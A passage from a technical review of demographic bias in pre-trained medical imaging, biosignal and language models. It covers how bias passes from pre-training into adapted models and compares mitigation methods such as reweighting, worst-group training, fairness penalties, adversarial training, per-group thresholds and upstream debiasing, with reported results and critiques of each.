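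Yang and colleagues found significant differences in disease rates between groups. The missed diagnoses are just as harmful whatever the cause, but if these differences explain them, a hospital might do better to change the threshold than to replace the encoder.

### Race in the features and race in the diagnosis

A probe on CheXzero's frozen features identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, female patients with 0.92 and patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94. Three radiologists who looked at the same 480 X-rays identified race barely better than chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that the demographic information in the features might cause the missed diagnoses.

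Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested that idea on 230,697 MIMIC images from 60,518 patients. They trained linear classifiers for ten findings on the features of frozen encoders. Then they subtracted everything in the features that a linear model could predict from one patient characteristic, retrained the classifiers and measured how much AUC they lost. These are averages over six encoders:

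| Characteristic | AUC of a probe for it | AUC lost after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex and race were easier to predict from the features than heart failure was, but the classifiers relied much more on heart failure. Removing race left the racial gap in accuracy almost unchanged (0.070 instead of 0.071), while removing two heart conditions that correlate with race widened it to 0.079. The researchers tested CheXzero separately because its pre-training had included MIMIC images. It also had a very small loss (0.0013) but a much larger racial gap (0.059).

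The racial gap for each finding is the difference between the best and worst of four racial groups, so it can never be negative, and random error in the smaller groups inflates it. Averaged over the findings, the four groups' AUCs ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767. The method also removes only linear information. A small neural network could still recover race from the altered features with an AUC of 0.91, so a more complex classifier might use information that these linear ones could not.

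In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used more complex classifiers on a frozen encoder called Rad-DINO. The most complex one learned how heavily to weigh each part of the image and drew on four of the encoder's layers. It had the highest AUC on all eight labels tested, including 0.855 for pneumonia, compared with 0.791 for a linear classifier. Race was also easiest to detect from its features, but the gaps between groups shrank for some diseases and grew for others. When the researchers restricted it to early layers, race became harder to detect and some of the gaps grew.

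Trying to remove group information can also damage a model. *FairLLaVA* (2026) studies models that write chest X-ray reports. An adversarial method, which penalises a model for revealing the patient's group, scored 9.36 on a measure of clinical quality, while the paper's proposed method scored 34.32.

### Better encoders in pathology

In pathology, changing the encoder seems to have helped more than changing how developers trained on the target data. Vaidya, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models to distinguish subtypes of breast and lung cancer and to predict a mutation in brain tumours. Most of the training slides came from white patients. In tests on slides from over 4,300 patients, the models were more accurate for white patients than for Black patients, by 3.7% for breast cancer subtypes, 10.9% for lung cancer subtypes and 16% for the brain tumour mutation, according to Mass General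 Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models*.

Giving more weight to under-represented patients in training reduced these gaps only slightly. Encoders pre-trained without labels on large collections reduced them more, but did not close them. The study's code instructions, reposted on Ecosyste.ms, list an ordinary network trained on ImageNet and two encoders built for pathology, CTransPath and UNI.

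The earlier distinction between feature bias and classifier bias may explain this. If the features describe a tumour poorly in some patients, better features can supply the missing detail, but giving extra weight to the few Black patients in the training data can't. Here, a stronger pre-trained model helped reduce the gap, and the mostly white target data were a likely source of it. The results don't show whether the remaining gap comes from the encoders, the target data or chance, and some groups in the study were small.

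A later project found that several major pathology models had unequal accuracy by gender, race and age, and Harvard Medical School reports that a training framework called FAIR-Path reduced these gaps. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* puts the largest reduction at 88.5%.

### Two methods called FairTune

Panchumarthi, Kataria and colleagues (2025), in *FairTune*, estimated heart rate from a light sensor on the skin. Their model, PPG-GPT, had learned from more than 200 million short recordings, mostly from intensive care. They fine-tuned all of its weights on one of three datasets and tested it on the others:

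- DaLiA, from wrist sensors, with 35,099 samples from women and 29,598 from men
- BUT-PPG, from smartphones, with 1,986 and 1,902
- MIMIC, from hospital monitors, with 6,804 and 4,123

They compared ordinary fine-tuning with three remedies. Inverse-frequency weighting samples the smaller group more often, GroupDRO samples the group with the larger error more often, and adversarial debiasing discourages features that reveal the patient's sex. Each cell shows the average error in beats per minute, followed by the gap in error between men and women.

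| Trained on → tested on | Ordinary | Inverse frequency | GroupDRO | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaLiA → BUT-PPG | 19.23 / 2.36 | 13.44 / 1.30 | 15.47 / 0.68 | 14.49 / 0.70 |
| DaLiA → MIMIC | 24.74 / 0.80 | 22.72 / 1.06 | 22.46 / 1.20 | 22.70 / 1.16 |
| BUT-PPG → DaLiA | 17.62 / 6.99 | 17.65 / 6.86 | 18.18 / 7.12 | 19.47 / 7.15 |
| BUT-PPG → MIMIC | 24.74 / 0.85 | 24.62 / 0.86 | 20.14 / 1.90 | 24.92 / 0.89 |
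| MIMIC → BUT-PPG | 18.68 / 4.93 | 29.64 / 3.76 | 37.02 / 2.03 | 27.21 / 4.85 |
| MIMIC → DaLiA | 34.95 / 6.75 | 25.24 / 7.59 | 42.15 / 7.33 | 36.54 / 8.01 |

The paper's text describes the remedies as consistently reducing the gaps, but in this table they widened the gap in 11 of 18 cases, sometimes only slightly. They reduced both error and gap only when the model was transferred from DaLiA to BUT-PPG. Even there, inverse-frequency weighting is unlikely to have caused the 30% drop in error. DaLiA is 54% female, so the method barely changes the weights, giving women's samples 0.92 and men's 1.09. Variation between training runs is a more likely explanation, since the 95% interval for ordinary fine-tuning is 12.61 to 25.85.

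GroupDRO's smaller gap in the fifth row came with an error twice as large. The same happened on a smaller scale when the researchers trained and tested on BUT-PPG alone. GroupDRO cut the gap from 3.15 to 0.18, mostly by raising the error for women from 8.40 to 10.79, while the error for men fell only from 11.54 to 10.96.

Some of these gaps may have nothing to do with pre-training. In DaLiA, the middle half of heart rates runs from 73 to 97 beats per minute for women and from 73 to 110 for men. If heart rates roughly follow a bell curve, a model that ignored the sensor and always guessed the median would be off by an average of about 14 beats per minute for women and 22 for men. The model fine-tuned on BUT-PPG had similar errors, 14.42 and 21.41. Men's heart rates varied more in this dataset, so reweighting the training samples could do little about the gap.

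The study also can't show how much bias the model inherited. Before fine-tuning, the model's errors were between 78 and 94 beats per minute, about as large as the heart rates themselves, so it evidently couldn't do the task yet. The study doesn't report the gap for that stage.

The other *FairTune* (Dutt, Bohdal and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier, unrelated method for medical images. It starts from the observation that a large network can fit its training images perfectly, and so performs equally well on all groups in the training data. Gaps appear only on new patients, when the network generalises worse for some groups than for others. Updating fewer weights might narrow these gaps. The method divides a network pre-trained on ImageNet into 36 parts and searches for the combination of parts to fine-tune that gives the worst-off group the highest AUC on validation data.

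They tested it on seven datasets, including skin lesions, eye photographs and chest X-rays. These are averages over 14 combinations of dataset and patient characteristic, with AUC in percent:

| Method | Overall AUC | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 68.1 | 64.0 | 6.6 |
| Frozen features | 78.1 | 73.4 | 7.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 79.9 | 76.7 | 4.6 |
| FairTune (2023) | 85.7 | 83.1 | 3.6 |

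Freezing the features gave the largest average gap, which fits Glocker and colleagues' concern about frozen encoders. On the skin images of Fitzpatrick17k, training from scratch gave a smaller gap between skin types than full fine-tuning (1.6 points against 3.8), but the worst-off group's AUC was also much lower (72.3% against 94.9%). FairTune's search took 48 hours of GPU time on that dataset, compared with about one hour for a single ordinary training run.

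### Equipment, labels and inherited bias

A gap between groups can also come from the equipment. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports broadly similar accuracy across age, sex and race for a brain-scan encoder, but larger differences between scanner manufacturers for two types of scan. The encoder may well have inherited this bias from pre-training, where most of the scans came from Siemens machines. If hospitals that mainly serve one racial group used a different brand, the same bias would appear as racial bias in an audit by race alone.

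Label errors cause a different problem by distorting the test itself. Many chest X-ray datasets use software to extract labels from radiologists' written reports. Suppose two groups each have 100 ill and 400 healthy patients, and a model flags 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy in both. If the reports omit the illness of 20 ill patients in group B, the test counts those patients as healthy. The model flags 18 of them, which raises its measured false-positive rate in group B from 10% to 13.8% (58 out of 420). The rate in group A stays at 10%, so the reports create the entire gap even though the model treats both groups identically.

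A disease can also look different in different groups. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* examined a skin-condition model that was less accurate for some ages. The model's features encoded age, which correlated with the diagnosis, but the researchers found no clear sign that the model relied on age as a shortcut. They mention other possible causes, including that hair loss follows different patterns in women and men, so a model may need more examples of the harder pattern.

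Testing several encoders on the same patients can help narrow down the causes of a gap between patient groups. If the gap stays the same across encoders, the target data or the test is more likely to be responsible. *Benchmarking Vision Encoders for Image Classification in Ophthalmology* found modest gaps by sex and age that were broadly similar across all its encoders. This evidence is weaker if the encoders share a bias, as they might if they were pre-trained on similar data.

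Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models*, built two encoders that differed only in their pre-training data. One was pre-trained on 904,170 retinal photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, and the other on the same number from a diabetes screening programme in Shanghai.

| Pre-training data | Moorfields | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
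| Under 40 | 1.5% | 27.9% |
| 40 to 70 | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Over 70 | 51.8% | 3.6% |
| Female | 52.8% | 36.8% |
| Ethnicity | Mixed, 45.9% White | All Chinese |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 8.71% | 1.4% |

The researchers adapted both encoders to detect two diabetic eye diseases in the same Moorfields patients. The Shanghai encoder did better than the other on patients under 40 and worse on those over 70. With frozen features, its AUC for diabetic retinopathy was 0.073 higher in the younger group and 0.047 lower in the older one. The pattern also appeared with full fine-tuning. Both encoders were tested on the same images and labels, so errors in the test can't easily explain why each did better on the ages that were more common in its pre-training data.

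Sex and ethnicity showed no such pattern. The Shanghai encoder's pre-training data included no White patients, yet in one test of diabetic macular oedema its AUC for White patients was 0.111 higher than the Moorfields encoder's. Zhou and colleagues suggest that age matters more because it visibly changes the retina's blood vessels, whereas they found few differences between sexes or ethnic groups after accounting for other characteristics.

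The two sets of photographs also came from different cameras and from populations with different disease rates, so age was not the only difference. To test the effect of age more directly, the researchers replaced about a third of the Moorfields images with 300,000 synthetic images matched to the ages of Shanghai's younger patients. Detection of diabetic retinopathy in young patients improved significantly with both frozen features and full fine-tuning, while overall accuracy stayed about the same.

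## Mitigation during adaptation

Zhou and colleagues pre-trained their retinal encoder themselves, so they could change what it had learned. A developer who downloads a finished model usually has to correct it during adaptation or adjust its decisions afterwards. Both approaches are target-stage mitigation, whereas upstream mitigation changes the pre-trained model before anyone adapts it.

The main methods differ in what they change and in when the developer needs to know which group a person belongs to.

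| Method | What it changes | When it needs group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting and resampling | How much each example counts | In training |
| Worst-group training | Which group's errors matter most | In training |
| Fairness penalty | The loss, by adding a cost for unequal errors | In training |
| Adversarial training | The loss, by adding a cost for revealing the group | In training |
| Separate thresholds | The cut-off for a decision | To set the cut-offs, then for every decision |
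| Masking or splitting features | The features and the final classifier | In training |

### Reweighting and resampling

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so large groups have the most influence. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each example by a weight, commonly

weight = N / (G × N_g)

where N is the number of examples, G the number of groups and N_g the size of the example's own group. Every group then has the same total weight. Take CelebA's hair-colour task, with one group for each combination of gender and hair colour. Each of the 1,387 blond men gets a weight of about 29, and each of the 71,629 women without blond hair gets 0.57.

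Resampling instead balances the groups by repeating or dropping examples. In *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) balanced CelebA by dropping examples. They kept 1,569 pictures per group because the training and validation sets together had only that many pictures of blond men. This left 6,276 of 182,637 pictures, or about 3%.

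One experiment froze the features of a network pre-trained on ImageNet and trained only a new final classifier to recognise blond hair. The equalized-odds gap, measured as the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates, was 41.2 percentage points with unbalanced pictures and 11.4 with balanced ones. A weighted measure of accuracy fell from 87.1% to 85.6%.

Balancing the data stops a misleading cue from being useful on the target task, but the model learns to rely less on the cue only if the cue still causes errors in training. A large network that already classifies every training image correctly makes no such errors, so giving some images more weight has little effect.

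Developers can also clean a language model's fine-tuning text, although that brought no consistent improvement in Görge and colleagues' tests.

### Worst-group training and fairness penalties

Worst-group training replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst. The training objective is

min over θ of [ max over g of L_g(θ) ]

where θ is the model's weights and L_g is the average loss in group g. Suppose 98% of patients belong to a group with a loss of 0.2 and 2% to a group with a loss of 0.8. Halving the smaller group's loss lowers the overall average only from 0.212 to 0.204, but it lowers the worst-group loss from 0.8 to 0.4.

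GroupDRO, Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm for minimizing the worst group's loss, keeps a weight q_g for each group. For each batch, it multiplies q_g by e^(ηL_g), where L_g is the group's loss and η is a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then takes a training step on the weighted sum of the group losses. Groups with high losses therefore gain influence until their losses come down.

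A fairness penalty adds the gap between groups to the loss. For equalized odds, Mao and colleagues minimise

L + α × (FPR gap + FNR gap)

where L is the ordinary prediction loss and α sets the strength of the penalty. FPR is the false-positive rate, and FNR is the false-negative rate, the share of dangerous lesions that the model misses. In the clinic's terms, with p as the predicted probability of danger:

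FPR gap = | mean p for harmless lesions in group A − mean p for harmless lesions in group B |

FNR gap = | mean (1 − p) for dangerous lesions in group A − mean (1 − p) for dangerous lesions in group B |

The penalty uses probabilities because a yes-or-no decision changes abruptly at the threshold, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow.

The paper's formula divides each sum by the size of the whole group, not by the number of harmless or dangerous cases in it. On balanced data, this only halves the penalty. On CelebA's unbalanced validation set, where 2% of men and 25% of women are blond, it could favor the less fair model. A model that missed half of the blond men and a tenth of the blond women would have an FNR gap of 0.014, while one that missed a fifth of each would have a gap of 0.046.

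Mao and colleagues tried both objectives on networks that had been trained to predict hair colour on CelebA itself. Each cell gives the result on the training images, then the result on new images.

| What they trained | Equalized-odds gap (points) | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network, fairness objective | 0.0 / 49.9 | 100% / 39.3% |
| Last layer, unbalanced data | 30.8 / 32.7 | 63.3% / 59.8% |
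| Last layer, balanced data | 10.0 / 20.7 | 87.2% / 73.2% |
| Last layer, unbalanced data, fairness objective | 17.7 / 15.3 | 87.9% / 71.7% |
| Last layer, balanced data, fairness objective | 3.1 / 10.7 | 86.8% / 80.3% |

The researchers used the penalty as the fairness objective for the middle column and the worst-group loss for the right-hand column. When they trained the whole network, it fitted the training pictures perfectly. The gap on those pictures was zero, which left nothing for the penalty to correct, but the gap on new pictures was 50 points. Training only the last layer makes memorising the training set much harder, because that layer can only reweigh 512 features.

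Training only the last layer avoided this problem, as did updating any single block of layers except the input layer. Updating the earliest block usually worked best.

Balanced data may help more than these results suggest, because 1,387 of the 1,569 pictures of blond men in this set were ones the network had already trained on. Kirichenko and colleagues had found such pictures less useful than unseen ones. With unseen pictures and a larger network, they reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.3% on this task without any fairness objective.

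With frozen ImageNet features, the penalty was much more useful when combined with balanced data. For hair colour, the penalty alone reduced the gap from 41.2 points to 30.2, balanced data alone reduced it to 11.4, and the two together reduced it to 6.2. In a second task, judging age from faces in the UTKFace dataset, the penalty alone slightly widened the gap between men and women, from 18.5 points to 19.7. Balanced data alone reduced it to 12.7, and the combination reduced it to 3.3.

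Worst-group training can make a model perform worse for the better-off group, as GroupDRO did in the heart-rate study, although it doesn't reward this the way a penalty on the gap between groups does.

In *Robust Debias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) applied worst-group training to BERT and three related language models. They fine-tuned the models to fill in hidden words that refer to people in about 157,000 template sentences about gender, race or religion. Their own variant, RobustDebias, trains a small network to sort the sentences into six groups, giving rarer topics more weight, and then focuses training on the sentences with the highest losses in each group. It requires a label for the kind of bias each sentence concerns, but not a list of biased words.

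On StereoSet, a test of stereotyped associations, BERT preferred the stereotype to its opposite in 59.2% of cases after ordinary fine-tuning and in 52.3% after RobustDebias. A model with no preference would score 50%. Gandhi and colleagues trained each model only once per method, so some of the smaller differences between methods could be due to chance.

A larger problem is that the labelled groups are topics rather than groups of people. Sentences about women and men both belong to "gender", so a model could have equal losses across topics and still treat women and men unequally. StereoSet also measures intrinsic bias rather than bias on a target task.

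### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, a second network, the adversary, tries to predict each person's group from the main model's features or output. The main model learns its task while making the adversary's job harder:

min over the model, max over the adversary, of [ L_task − λ L_group ]

L_group is the adversary's prediction error. Training adjusts the adversary to lower this error and the main model to raise it. λ sets how much performance on the main task is traded for a higher L_group.

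*FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) included a standard adversarial method in its comparison. In one task, a network pre-trained on ImageNet predicted whether annotators had labelled a celebrity attractive. The method cut the demographic-parity gap between men and women from 52.8 to 45.9 points without lowering accuracy. When one gender made up only 5% of the training data, the method barely reduced the gap, from 54.0 to 52.3 points.

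On census data, where the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, the demographic-parity gap fell from 19.4 to 6.1 points, although the result varied widely between runs (standard deviation 5.7). The model thus predicted high incomes for women and men at more similar rates. But the true-positive-rate gap grew from 9.3 to 21.8 points, meaning that among people who did have high incomes, the share the model correctly identified differed more between women and men.

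Information can remain in a model even when the adversary fails to recover it. After adversarial training on the census data, a new linear probe recovered gender with 80.0% accuracy, compared with 71.7% after ordinary training. The adversary may have been too weak, or the main model may have learned to defeat only that particular adversary. Adversarial training can also remove information that the task needs, as it apparently did in the models that wrote chest X-ray reports.

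### Separate decision thresholds

The simplest correction changes the score at which the model flags a patient, without changing the model. Hardt and colleagues proposed choosing a different threshold for each group, using labelled data to measure each group's error rates.

In the earlier clinic example, the model found 18 of 20 dangerous lesions in group A but only 12 of 20 in group B. The developer could lower group B's threshold until the model found 18 in both groups. Suppose this raised false alarms in group B from 8 to 24 out of 80 harmless lesions. The true-positive-rate gap would fall from 30 points to zero, but the false-positive-rate gap would grow from 7.5 to 27.5 points. Accuracy in group B would also drop from 84% to 74%. The change may still be worthwhile if a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary appointment.

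When a model ranks one group's patients less accurately, a single threshold per group generally can't equalise both error rates across groups. Hardt and colleagues propose choosing at random between two thresholds for some patients, which usually means deliberately making worse decisions for the group the model ranks more accurately. Only better features or a better classifier can improve the ranking itself.

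Another drawback, as Mao and colleagues point out, is that the system needs to know each person's group whenever it makes a decision. Some organisations don't collect that information, and the law may forbid its use. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991, for example, prohibits different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests. Reweighting, penalties and adversarial training need group labels only during training.

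### Changing inherited weights and features

The other methods try to change what the adapted model takes from the pre-trained one. Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Bias Mitigation in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Enhanced Fairness and Efficiency*, filter the weights in the last layer and leave the features frozen. They start from the observation that men and women can depend on different weights. For each group, they estimate how much a weight matters from its Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the loss:

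importance = average of (∂L/∂w)²

The method averages the two groups' importance scores equally, so that a large group doesn't dominate. If 90% of the data come from men, a weight that matters only for women would keep a tenth of its importance score in an ordinary average, but keeps half in the equal average. The method then replaces the original weight matrix W with the product of two smaller matrices, A and B, chosen to reproduce the important weights most accurately, and fine-tunes A and B on the new task.

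Zhang and Zhou's method preserves weights that either group needs, but it doesn't stop the classifier from using gender, so the fairness gains were small. On the census data, it reduced the equalized-odds gap (here the sum of the two error-rate gaps) from 0.223 to 0.197. The demographic-parity gap fell from 0.192 to 0.180, a change smaller than the variation between runs. A strong equalized-odds penalty reduced the equalized-odds gap further, to 0.147, but raised the error rate from 16.2% to 18.8%. Zhang and Zhou's method lowered the error rate slightly, to 15.8%, and trained only 46 parameters instead of 742.

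Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SWiFT*, do change the features. Their method starts with a trained model and a smaller labelled dataset, balanced between groups. It computes two importance scores for every weight, one for prediction and one for bias, using the same squared-gradient idea. The bias score comes from a version of the equalized-odds penalty. The two scores determine how far each weight may move:

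M = tanh(bias importance / prediction importance)

A weight that matters four times as much for bias as for prediction gets M ≈ 1 and can change freely. If it instead matters four times as much for prediction, M is about 0.24, which cuts its gradient to about a quarter. SWiFT first fine-tunes the features under this mask, mainly for fairness. It then sets the most bias-related weights in the final classifier to zero and retrains that classifier, mainly for accuracy.

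One of their tests is close to the clinic's problem. They took a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, trained it to recognise melanoma on about 45,000 images, and corrected it for skin tone with about 3,600 others. They then tested it on two separate collections of skin images:

| Correction | Fitzpatrick17k, AUC | Fitzpatrick17k, gap | DDI, AUC | DDI, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.586 | 0.159 | 0.601 | 0.113 |
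| Whole network, balanced data | 0.586 | 0.160 | 0.592 | 0.141 |
| Whole network, balanced data and penalty | 0.587 | 0.123 | 0.580 | 0.128 |
| Last layer, Mao and colleagues' method | 0.571 | 0.113 | 0.590 | 0.088 |
| SWiFT | 0.668 | 0.096 | 0.625 | 0.064 |

The gap is the difference in equalized odds between lighter and darker skin. Balanced data alone did not narrow it. Mao and colleagues' method narrowed it but lowered AUC somewhat, while SWiFT narrowed the gap and raised AUC. Even so, an AUC of 0.668 is poor for a cancer test, so a smaller gap doesn't make this model fit for use.

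Changing the features was an important part of the improvement. On Fitzpatrick17k, correcting only the final classifier reduced the gap to 0.146 and left the AUC at 0.586. Correcting only the features reduced the gap to 0.125 and raised the AUC to 0.605. Combining the two corrections gave much better results than either alone.

Last-layer correction did worse on chest X-rays. On the CheXpert dataset, the gap between younger and older patients was 0.051 before correction, 0.056 after Mao and colleagues' method and 0.025 after SWiFT. With a different network, DenseNet-121, SWiFT reduced the gap only from 0.048 to 0.042, a change well within the variation between runs.

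*FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) keeps the pre-trained network frozen and adds two sets of small trainable modules, called adapters, to its layers. One set learns features for the task. The other learns features that predict the person's group, and the method adds random noise to these before passing them to the final classifier. Extra terms in the loss push the two sets of features apart and penalise the demographic-parity gap.

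Tang and colleagues tested which parts matter by adding them one at a time. These are results for recognising a smile, with gender as the group, and a big nose, with age as the group:

| Model | Smile, accuracy | Smile, gap | Big nose, accuracy | Big nose, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter, no correction | 89.6% | 16.4 points | 81.2% | 30.8 points |
| One adapter, fairness penalty | 91.4% | 11.1 points | 80.7% | 22.2 points |
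| Full FairNVT | 93.1% | 9.1 points | 83.4% | 22.9 points |

The penalty alone accounted for about three quarters of the improvement in the smile gap and did slightly better than the full method on the nose gap. The second adapter and the noise mostly improved accuracy.

The noise also hides less information about gender than it seems to. A probe predicted gender from the combined features with 52.1% accuracy, close to guessing. But the combined features include the task features unchanged, and a probe on those alone reached 68.3%. Adding noisy features can't remove information from the task features, so the noise must have made that information harder for the probe to use. Averaging the noisy features over 50 runs on the same picture raised the probe's accuracy to 92.5%.

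FairSplit, the method Shkabrii and colleagues propose, divides the features in two. The final classifier sees only the part called the Fair Space, while a Sensitive Space collects information about the group. For each feature, the method compares how much its values vary among people with the same task label (V_label) and among people in the same group (V_group). It keeps the feature for the classifier if

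V_group / (V_label + V_group) > 0.5

A feature that mostly tracks gender varies little within each gender, so V_group is small and the feature goes to the Sensitive Space.

During training, the method also changes the features so that the division becomes cleaner. It uses a measure of statistical dependence called HSIC, which in its simplest form adds up the squared covariances between the features and the group labels. Training lowers HSIC in the Fair Space and raises it in the Sensitive Space. For a linear final classifier, Shkabrii and colleagues prove that

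gap in average scores ≤ c × B × √(K d) × √HSIC

where K is the number of classes, d the number of features in the Fair Space, B the largest weight in the classifier and c a constant that grows as the smallest group shrinks. The guarantee concerns average scores, not final decisions, and it says nothing about equalized odds. It can also be loose. In trained models, the bound was between 2 and 14 times the actual gap.

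A test of FairSplit used a large vision model to judge from a photograph whether a person was at least 30 years old. FairSplit fine-tuned all the network's layers and kept 552 of its 768 features for the classifier. The gap between men and women fell from 23.0 to 9.5 points in demographic parity and from 22.3 to 8.1 points in true-positive rate. The model kept 97% of its average precision, a measure of how well it ranks people aged 30 or older above the rest.

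On the attractiveness task, the demographic-parity gap fell from 52.8 to 18.3 points. A simpler version, which lowered HSIC in all the features without splitting them, reduced the gap to 26.6 points, so most of the benefit came from the dependence penalty and the rest from the split.

Annotators had labelled one gender attractive 40 percentage points more often than the other. If a model's predictions have a gap of only 18.3 points, its error rates for the two genders, measured against those labels, must add up to at least 21.7%. That may be reasonable when the labels are opinions about attractiveness, but if the 40-point gap reflected a real difference in disease rates, the errors would be wrong diagnoses.

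### Missing labels, new tasks and reused features

All of these methods require data labeled with the relevant groups. On the attractiveness task, Shkabrii and colleagues tested the effect of missing and incorrect gender labels. With 30% missing, FairSplit's gap rose from 18.3 to 28.0 points, still far below the 52.8 points of ordinary training. With 30% incorrect, the benefit disappeared.

The clinic's developer could record more characteristics, but the groups soon become too small. Two sexes, five age bands, four racial categories and two diagnoses make 80 combinations. With 2,000 photographs, that leaves an average of 25 per combination, and some would have none. If a group is missing from the target data, the developer can't calculate its weight, loss or error rate, so none of these methods can correct the model's behaviour towards it. The span argument suggests that an inherited bias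 is most likely to survive in that case.

A correction is also specific to its task. If the clinic next adapts the same pre-trained model to grade burns, it starts again from the original features and needs burn photographs with group labels. Another clinic that downloads the model has to do the same. Reusing the corrected model may not help either, because the next developer will replace the final classifier, and doing so brought back most of the bias in Orgad and colleagues' test.

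FairSplit is a partial exception. In another experiment, Shkabrii and colleagues trained a small network on top of CLIP's frozen features to recognise high cheekbones, using gender labels to create the Fair Space. They then froze the small network and trained a new linear classifier on top of it to recognise young faces, this time without gender labels. The demographic-parity gap was 9.1 points, compared with 21.4 for a model trained in the same two stages without FairSplit. Results were similar with two other pre-trained networks. A developer could therefore reuse some of the debiasing work for another task, at least if it involves the same kind of pictures and the same groups.

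The protection depends on the next developer using a simple classifier. On CLIP's features, a linear probe recovered gender from the Fair Space with only 50% to 64% accuracy, but a small neural network reached 89% to 97%. A more complex classifier could use the gender information if it helped with the new task. Tang and colleagues similarly warn that FairNVT's task features may not be reliable as debiased features for other tasks.

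Developers still have reason to correct a model during adaptation, because they know what it will do and whom its mistakes will harm. The company that pre-trained the clinic's model couldn't have known that someone would use it to find dangerous lesions, or that missing one would be worse than raising a false alarm. The clinic can measure both errors on its own patients and choose a penalty or threshold accordingly.

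Even a fair pre-trained model may need mitigation during adaptation. Zhang and Zhou trained a model on census data with a strong equalized-odds penalty, which reduced its gap to 0.008. They then fine-tuned the last layer on more data from the same census without the penalty. The gap rose to 0.186, close to the 0.223 of a model pre-trained without a fairness penalty.

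## Mitigation before adaptation and its limits

If the company that pre-trained the clinic's model corrected it for bias before release, every model built on it could benefit, including those of developers who have no group labels or never think about fairness. The company would also need to do this work only once.

Steed and colleagues' upstream mitigation had almost no effect on the biographies task, but they tried only one debiasing method. Other researchers have had more success.

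### Debiasing a language model, then fine-tuning it

In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues first fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset with a bias correction. They then replaced the final classifier with a new one and fine-tuned the whole network on another dataset without any correction.

To stop the model from treating group names as signs of hate speech, they measured how much its output changed when they deleted a word w from a text x, and called this φ(w, x). The first stage minimised

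prediction loss + λ × (sum of φ(w, x)² over the group names in the text)

If deleting "Muslim" from "I am a Muslim" changes the output by 0.5, the penalty is 0.25λ. Adversarial training was also used for African American English and gender.

The table compares a correction applied directly to the target task with three starting points for the second stage. Lower is better in every row. The hate-speech rows give the sum of the absolute differences between each group name's false-positive rate and the overall rate, measured on a set of template sentences. The dialect row gives the percentage of tweets in African American English that the model wrongly flagged as toxic, assuming all were harmless. The pronoun row gives the difference in performance between sentences that fit gender stereotypes and those that contradict them.

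| First stage → target task | No first stage | First stage, uncorrected | First stage, corrected | Corrected on the target task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Gab posts → other half, hate speech | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront → Gab, hate speech | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab → Stormfront, hate speech | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Toxic tweets → other toxic tweets, dialect | 21.2 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 22.5 |
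| Biographies → pronouns | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 | – |

The difference between the third and fourth columns is the effect of the correction. When both stages used posts from the same website, the correction accounted for about two thirds of the improvement over having no first stage. When the first stage used Stormfront posts and the second used Gab posts, it accounted for less than a quarter, and the remaining 1.8 points are well within the variation between runs. Most of that improvement came from training on a second hate-speech dataset. The benefit disappeared on the pronoun task, where training on biographies made the model more biased and the correction reversed only part of the increase.

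The dialect row is the best case for upstream mitigation, because correcting the model before adaptation caused nearly all of the improvement and correcting it on the target task didn't help.

Jin and colleagues also tried to correct several biases in one first stage. Combining Gab posts with toxic tweets worked for both biases, but combining Stormfront posts with toxic tweets did not. The resulting Gab classifiers were right on 66% to 68% of news sentences that mention a group but contain no hate, compared with 72% without any first stage. In one version that covered three biases, five of six runs produced a model that could barely do the pronoun task.

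Freezing the model did not consistently preserve the correction better. It lowered the score on Gab from 12.2 to 7.8 but made the classifier less accurate, and on the dialect task it nearly doubled the false alarms, from 19% to 35%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a new classifier on frozen features is more limited and so relies on simple, misleading cues. The L²-SP penalty, which pulls the weights towards their starting values, gave no consistent benefit either.

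To find out why some of the correction survived, they tracked φ during the second stage. The correction had reduced both φ and its gradient, so the early steps of fine-tuning did little to restore the importance of group names. They do not guarantee that this will happen on a new task, and they advise developers to keep measuring bias there.

*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* proposes BiasUnlearn, which corrects newer language models without training them on a first task. The method makes stereotyped sentences less likely and their opposites more likely, while a further term in the loss keeps the model's output on unrelated text close to that of the original model. If the opposites become more likely than the stereotyped sentences, the method swaps the two sets so that the bias does not reverse. Training produces a low-rank correction, BA, which a developer can add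 to the model's weights.

The researchers computed BA for a pre-trained model and added it to the instruction-tuned version. On StereoSet, this correction reduced how often tuned Llama 3 8B chose the stereotype from 66.0% to 50.8%, where 50% is ideal. For tuned Mistral 7B, the rate fell from 65.2% to 53.6%, compared with 49.2% for a correction trained directly on the tuned model. Performance on other language tasks hardly changed. A company might therefore be able to publish a correction like a software patch.

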